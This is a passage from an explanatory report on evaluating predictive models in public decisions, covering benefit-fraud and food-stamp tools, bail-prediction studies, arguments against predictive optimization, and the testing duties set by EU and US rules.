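- Pause at once if anybody loses a payment before an officer has read the file.

Checking the third rule repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has about a 14% risk if the evaluator runs it five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result. She can keep the overall risk near 5% by counting a result as significant at each check only if chance would produce it no more than 1.6% of the time. The fourth rule needs no statistics, because a single case shows that a safeguard has failed.

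A small pilot will often miss a gap between groups, so finding none isn't enough to justify going ahead. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Amsterdam stopped because it couldn't exclude unintended discrimination with certainty, but no pilot, however large, could have met that condition. A workable rule sets a margin, for example that the share of women wrongly flagged must be no more than 3 percentage points above the share of men. If the true rate is 10% for both, the agency needs about 1,570 women and 1,570 men to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of that size.

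### The British trial on Universal Credit reviews

In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to check. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that staff will always make the decisions and that some of the model's criteria must remain confidential. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21% of the checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, identify a payment error.

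The model has to beat that 21%, and the comparison would be easy to run. To detect a rise to 28% with 80% power, the department would need about 590 reviews chosen by the model and 590 chosen by the present method. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years, so a third group chosen at random would add little to the total. They also interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. A trial could do the same to learn what burden a review places on someone whose claim was correct.

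The department has said it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected. To turn this into a stopping rule, it would have to state the expected hit rate, the largest acceptable gap between groups and the date of the decision. Stating these would not reveal the model's criteria to fraudsters.

An MP asked in October how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what share were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The answer may be accurate, since the model on trial selects claims for review, but it included none of the rates. The evaluator of the new model needs the same figures for reviews.

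The department's older model for advance payments shows why testers need more than one fairness measure. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the model's fairness assessment for 2024/25. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff rejected the same share of referred requests in both groups, so the false discovery rate (the share of referrals that were wrong) was about equal. But if a model refers one group twice as often with the same false discovery rate, it wrongly refers twice as many people per thousand in that group. By Amsterdam's measure, the department's model would fail on nationality. Referrals of claimants aged 35 and over were both more frequent and less often correct, and the department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

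### American tools for food-stamp errors

American states are moving faster, and have a financial reason to. Under a 2025 federal law, a state that makes too many errors in its food-stamp payments will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. CBPP, a research institute that opposes the change, warns in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that even states with low error rates will struggle to avoid paying. By late November 2026, states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find likely errors before payments go out, according to Marketplace. Florida's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for one contract, according to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*.

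The error rate is a dangerous measure of success for such a tool because it covers only payments that were too high or too low, and leaves out families the state wrongly refuses. Suppose 1,000 eligible families apply and 100 of them would receive the wrong amount, an error rate of 10% (counting families rather than dollars). A tool marks 150 complicated applications as risky, and overworked staff refuse them all. If 50 of those applications would have led to errors, the state now pays 850 families and makes 50 errors. Its error rate has fallen to 5.9%, although the tool has corrected no payments and 150 eligible families have been refused food assistance.

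A pilot should therefore also count wrongful refusals and the days until each family is paid. The state can randomly assign applications to be processed with or without the tool, and have experienced staff recheck a sample of refusals from both groups. A shadow run takes little extra work because states already review a random sample of food-stamp cases to calculate their error rates. They can run the tool on the original applications in that sample and check whether it flags the ones where reviewers found an error.

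Michigan once falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud with the help of an algorithm. In March, States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that the state had begun to use AI to review more food-stamp cases. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that in August the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked what evidence the state had that the system worked, and whether it made more mistakes when applications were complicated or came from people who speak English as a second language. A shadow run with enough applications of both kinds could answer these questions before the tool delays anyone's payment.

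## Deciding whether to deploy, and what the law requires

Before deciding whether the results of shadow runs and pilots are good enough, the evaluator should check that the task suits a predictive model at all. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a set of written questions about this for developers to answer. If an agency's "fraud" label mostly records honest mistakes, for example, good results on the other tests won't justify using the model.

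She can then put the results on one page. The table below is an example for an invented benefit-fraud model at the agency from the first section, which has 10,000 claimants and expects 1,350 flags a year. Officials wrote down the limits before seeing any results.

| Failure | Test | Result | Limit | Who bears the harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers investigate correct claims | Pilot, with claims randomly assigned to the model or a simple rule | Hit rate 30%, against 27% for the rule | At least 5 points above the rule | Claimants | No, the time and worry are gone |
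| Claimants lower their scores by gaming | Cheapest changes costing up to 20 euros | Model catches 72% of wrong claims instead of 80% | At least 70% | Agency | Mostly, by recovering the money later |
| A hostile neighbour triggers an investigation | One report added to each correct claim the model hadn't flagged | 4% become flagged | 0% | Claimant | No |
| Typing errors and late updates flip decisions | Errors added at the rates found in the correction log | 0.8% of decisions change | 1% | Claimants and agency | Yes, if an officer notices in time |
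| Equally accurate versions disagree | 101 retrained versions | 9% of flags have agreement below 75% | 10% | Claimants near the threshold | Partly |
| Wrong flags fall mainly on one group | False positive rates, measured with random checks | 14% for people with weak language skills, 9% for others | Gap of 3 points | People with weak language skills | Partly |
| Retraining shifts investigations towards one group | Ten simulated years | Tenants' share rises from 50% to 53% | Rise of 5 points | Tenants | Yes, by changing the training data |
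| Officers follow wrong scores | Planted errors | Wrong decisions rise by 8 points | 10 points | Claimants | Yes, if appeals work |
| Wrongly stopped money arrives late | 30 past appeals traced | The slowest took 19 weeks | 6 weeks | Claimants | The money, but not an eviction |

The model fails on four rows: the hit rate, the neighbour's report, the language gap and the appeals. The evaluator shouldn't average the rows, because good resistance to typing errors doesn't make up for a family losing its home. She should give the most weight to harms that nobody can undo. The agency can tolerate some gaming, since it may recover an overpayment next year.

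The agency could fix two of the failures fairly easily, by removing third-party reports from the model's features and hiring another appeals officer. Whether the fixes are worth making depends on what it would do without the model.

### What to compare the model with

Here are four ways to choose 1,350 claims for investigation, with invented hit rates scaled up to a full year:

| Method | Wrong claims found | Needless investigations | Hit rate |
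|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 68 | 1,282 | 5% |
| Caseworkers, as now | 270 | 1,080 | 20% |
| Simple rule | 362 | 988 | 27% |
| Model | 400 | 950 | 30% |

The simple rule investigates people whose declared income differs most from their tax data. The model finds only 38 more wrong claims a year than this rule. It finds almost six times as many as random selection, and a supplier would probably quote that comparison. If each extra claim found by using the model instead of the rule is worth 600 euros to the agency, the gain is 22,800 euros a year, and maintaining, testing and retraining the model could easily cost more. Liu and colleagues call this full expense the total cost of ownership and ask whether spending it improves people's lives more than the alternatives would.

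The 38 may be due to chance. If the model and the rule each chose 675 claims in the pilot, their hit rates differ by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The rule also meets the limit on the language gap, because it wrongly flags 12% of people with weak language skills and 10% of the others.

The agency should therefore not deploy the model. Instead, it should use the rule for 1,250 investigations and choose the other 100 people at random. If the best available rule had reached a hit rate of only 15%, the model would have spared about 200 households a needless investigation each year, and the agency would have had good reason to fix the model's failures and test it again.

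Rules and caseworkers need the same scrutiny as the model. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the manual rules an organisation would use without a model. Johnson and Zhang studied such rules for American housing vouchers and found that they mixed several values, such as helping the "deserving poor" and favouring local residents, without a clear goal. A model should not be required to make no errors, since no rule or caseworker could meet that standard. Amsterdam, for example, dropped its model in favour of caseworkers who were also biased.

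### The strongest case for prediction

The best-known evidence that a model can outperform human decision-makers comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used about 750,000 cases from New York City. The main concern under state law was whether the defendant would return to court.

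A court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 12 miss court. The model starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks ten more to jail. The lenient judge released those ten, so it is already known whether they returned. If seven of them missed court, then 8 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80.

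In their simulations, the model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. This is much better evidence than an accuracy figure because it compares the model with what real judges did and tries to account for the missing outcomes. But these are still simulated results, and no judge had to decide whether to follow the model.

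Later studies suggest that judges often do worse when they depart from a model's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges made override decisions no better than random ones. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* His estimate doesn't show that every judge would benefit from a model.

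The way a court presents a prediction also affects judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a lenient decision turned out badly. A simulation that only replaces the judges' ranking with a better one omits this effect.

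Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) make the broadest economic case for algorithms in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each was a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net cost to the public. Even so, they call for more development and careful evaluation, and don't claim that governments should necessarily use these algorithms more.

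### The case against predictive decision-making

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that people should treat predictive optimization as illegitimate until the developer justifies it. They define the term as using machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Bail and credit models fit this definition, but a map of burglary risk doesn't because it isn't about individuals. A benefit-fraud model fits only loosely because it looks for an error that already exists.

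They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that had serious consequences for people. They looked for seven flaws in each. The table gives an example of every flaw, with a reply that a defender of prediction could make:

| Flaw | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a poor decision | A student may be likely to drop out only because she is moving to another city, so extra help would be wasted on her | A trial can measure whether the decision helps |
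| The recorded outcome isn't the one that matters | Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs as a substitute for healthcare needs | Developers can choose a better label, and officials use poor substitutes too |
| Training cases differ from live ones | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Developers can recalibrate the tool with local data |
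| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Use the two-feature model if it beats the judge |
| Groups get different error rates | When base rates differ, a calibrated model can't generally give both groups the same false positive rate | Human decisions involve the same conflict but conceal it |
| Proper appeals use up the time saved | None of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate way to contest decisions | Include the appeals staff when deciding whether the model saves money |
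| People adapt to the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients who let their kidneys fail early | Fixed rules also invite gaming |

Some evidence supports several of these replies. According to Liu and colleagues, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. But an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin suggested little or no effect on students, so accurate predictions evidently don't guarantee that anyone benefits.

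The evidence that the flaws recur is also weaker than it first appears. Wang and colleagues found all seven flaws in all eight systems, but more than half of those 56 findings are based on partial or circumstantial evidence. They reasonably attribute this mainly to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. Still, the findings show that the flaws are common, but don't show that they always outweigh the benefits.

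Wang and colleagues' most persuasive objection is that a predictive model leaves out some of the available choices. Kleinberg and other researchers have argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem like this. Bail isn't one, because a court could help defendants turn up for their court date instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss it. The New York simulation compared two ways of deciding whom to jail, so it couldn't show whether such help would have worked better than either.

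They would demand more justification when the decision-maker is a public body, when the person has no alternative, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A benefit-fraud model meets all four conditions. The agency should therefore have to prove that using the model is justified, and it can't do so by citing the New York results. A model that decides on small loans for one of many competing lenders needs less justification.

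Wang and colleagues also provide 27 questions for anyone who wants to challenge or defend a system. If the answers are poor, Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives, including fixed eligibility categories and a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. An official can explain either of these to the person affected, but both still need testing.

### What European law requires

Current law puts a lighter burden of proof on developers than Wang and colleagues propose. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 probably comes closest to their proposal. It bans some uses and lists others as high-risk, including credit scoring, several police uses, and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. An agency might argue that the list doesn't cover a model that only selects claims for investigation. But it couldn't easily rely on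 the Act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks, because that exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

For high-risk systems, the developer has to do the following:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer must test the system before use against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which is the purpose of the "limit" column in the decision table.
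- Article 10 requires a check of the data for possible bias and for how well they represent the people the system will score.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets staff override the system and keeps them aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, protection against adversarial examples and tampering with the training data. If the system keeps learning in use, the developer must also limit feedback loops.

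Article 27 separately requires public bodies, and anyone who uses a model for credit scoring, to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment before first use. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the possible harms to them, the arrangements for human oversight and how people can complain. The article doesn't require anyone to measure those harms. An agency could also complete the assessment without planting errors in its reviewers' cases to test whether they catch them.

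The Act sets no minimum hit rate or maximum gap between groups, so two agencies could meet the same duties with very different limits. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. An agency that deploys a model in late 2026 would still be unwise to delay testing, since the tests take months and it may have to run them anyway.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act already prohibits basing an assessment of a person's risk of committing a crime solely on profiling or personality traits. It doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves room for argument, because a police force can say that an officer also considered the file. Maps that predict where burglaries will happen generally fall outside the ban, even though they can produce the feedback loops described earlier.

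### What American rules require

The main text for the federal government is a White House budget office memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It calls an AI system high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, write an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, and monitor the system afterwards. They must also train its operators and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal.

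The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using noncompliant high-impact systems, though a senior official in each agency can grant waivers. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a tool that a state chooses for its own food-stamp reviews.

Guidance for banks gives more technical detail, but banks don't have to follow it. In April 2026, three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes testing a model on cases from outside the training sample and from a later period, examining its data and assumptions, and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Under the guidance, reviewers should be independent experts with enough influence to force changes, and banks should validate the models they buy even if the vendor won't hand over the code.

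The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying with the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses and bad decisions at the bank. Under this definition, wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant counts mainly as lost business.

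The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, such as a language model that reads applicants' letters, but the bank's own controls should still apply. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Here is how the European, federal and banking texts compare with the tests described so far:

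| Test | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US federal memorandum | US bank guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the inputs | Foreseeable misuse | Not named | Not named |
| Training data and labels | Required | Data quality | Data quality and relevance |
| Small changes and attacks | Required where appropriate | Not named | Not named |
| Equally accurate models | Not named | Not named | Comparison with other models, as an option |
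| Feedback loops | Required if the system keeps learning in use | General monitoring | General monitoring |
| Reviewers and appeals | Human oversight and a way to complain | Training, oversight and appeals | Independent review of the model, but no appeals for applicants |
| Live cases before full use | Not named as a separate stage | Tests must reflect real-world outcomes | Data from a later period |

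None of the three includes random selection as a baseline, so a model could satisfy them all without anyone learning whether it does better than choosing at random.

### Fair lending after the 2026 rule

US lending discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use race but approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, while an equally accurate version approves 67% and 60%. Under a disparate-impact test, the lender may have to explain why it didn't choose the second version. The lender can find that version with the same retraining used to detect predictive multiplicity.

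Federal rules no longer require this for most consumer credit. A final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change. The article also mentions a lawsuit asking a federal court to strike the rule down.

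Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the disparate impact test still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and to other lending under some state laws. It expects the rule to have the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans. A lender that offers both mortgages and car loans has to be able to run the test anyway, so it would save little by skipping it for car loans.

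Other parts of Regulation B still require some testing and explanation. A lender that uses age in a credit score has to validate the scoring system statistically and revalidate it from time to time, and it can't count old age against an applicant. Lenders must also tell refused applicants the specific main reasons, but they don't have to check whether an equally accurate model would have given different reasons.

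### Public registers and audits

A law that requires a test is of limited use to claimants who don't know the model exists. Britain asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool in a central register. Each record describes what the tool does, why the organisation uses it, what data it needs and how staff take part in the decision. Organisations can leave out details that would help people cheat.

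The register is far from complete. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) counted 125 records, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 11 of the 125 mentioned fraud. The technology ministry admitted to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that some expected cases were missing. A record also doesn't prove how a tool works. Rotterdam stated in its register entry that its model did not use age, although the model relied on age more than on anything else.

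Officials usually withhold criteria, saying that fraudsters would use them. British freedom-of-information law allows a refusal if disclosure would harm the prevention or detection of crime and the public interest favours secrecy. The committee wanted all relevant uses of AI on the register, but without creating a "reference library for cyber criminals". It also wanted the government to use more data analysis against fraud and error, which cost between £55 billion and £81 billion a year.

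Keeping the features secret may slow gaming for a while, but it doesn't justify withholding the test results. An agency could publish nearly all of the decision table above, including the hit rates, the gaps between groups and the time appeals take, without helping anyone lower a score. It could leave out the row about the neighbour until it has fixed that problem.

Published results that cover only bias don't show whether a tool predicts accurately. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but that he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. He cites a video-interview tool that scored the same video much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still be useless to the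 employer.

A developer can also make a model look fair under audit, so auditors need access to the deployed model and its live decisions. An agency that buys a model should secure that access in the contract, because the vendor has little reason to grant it once the agency has paid.
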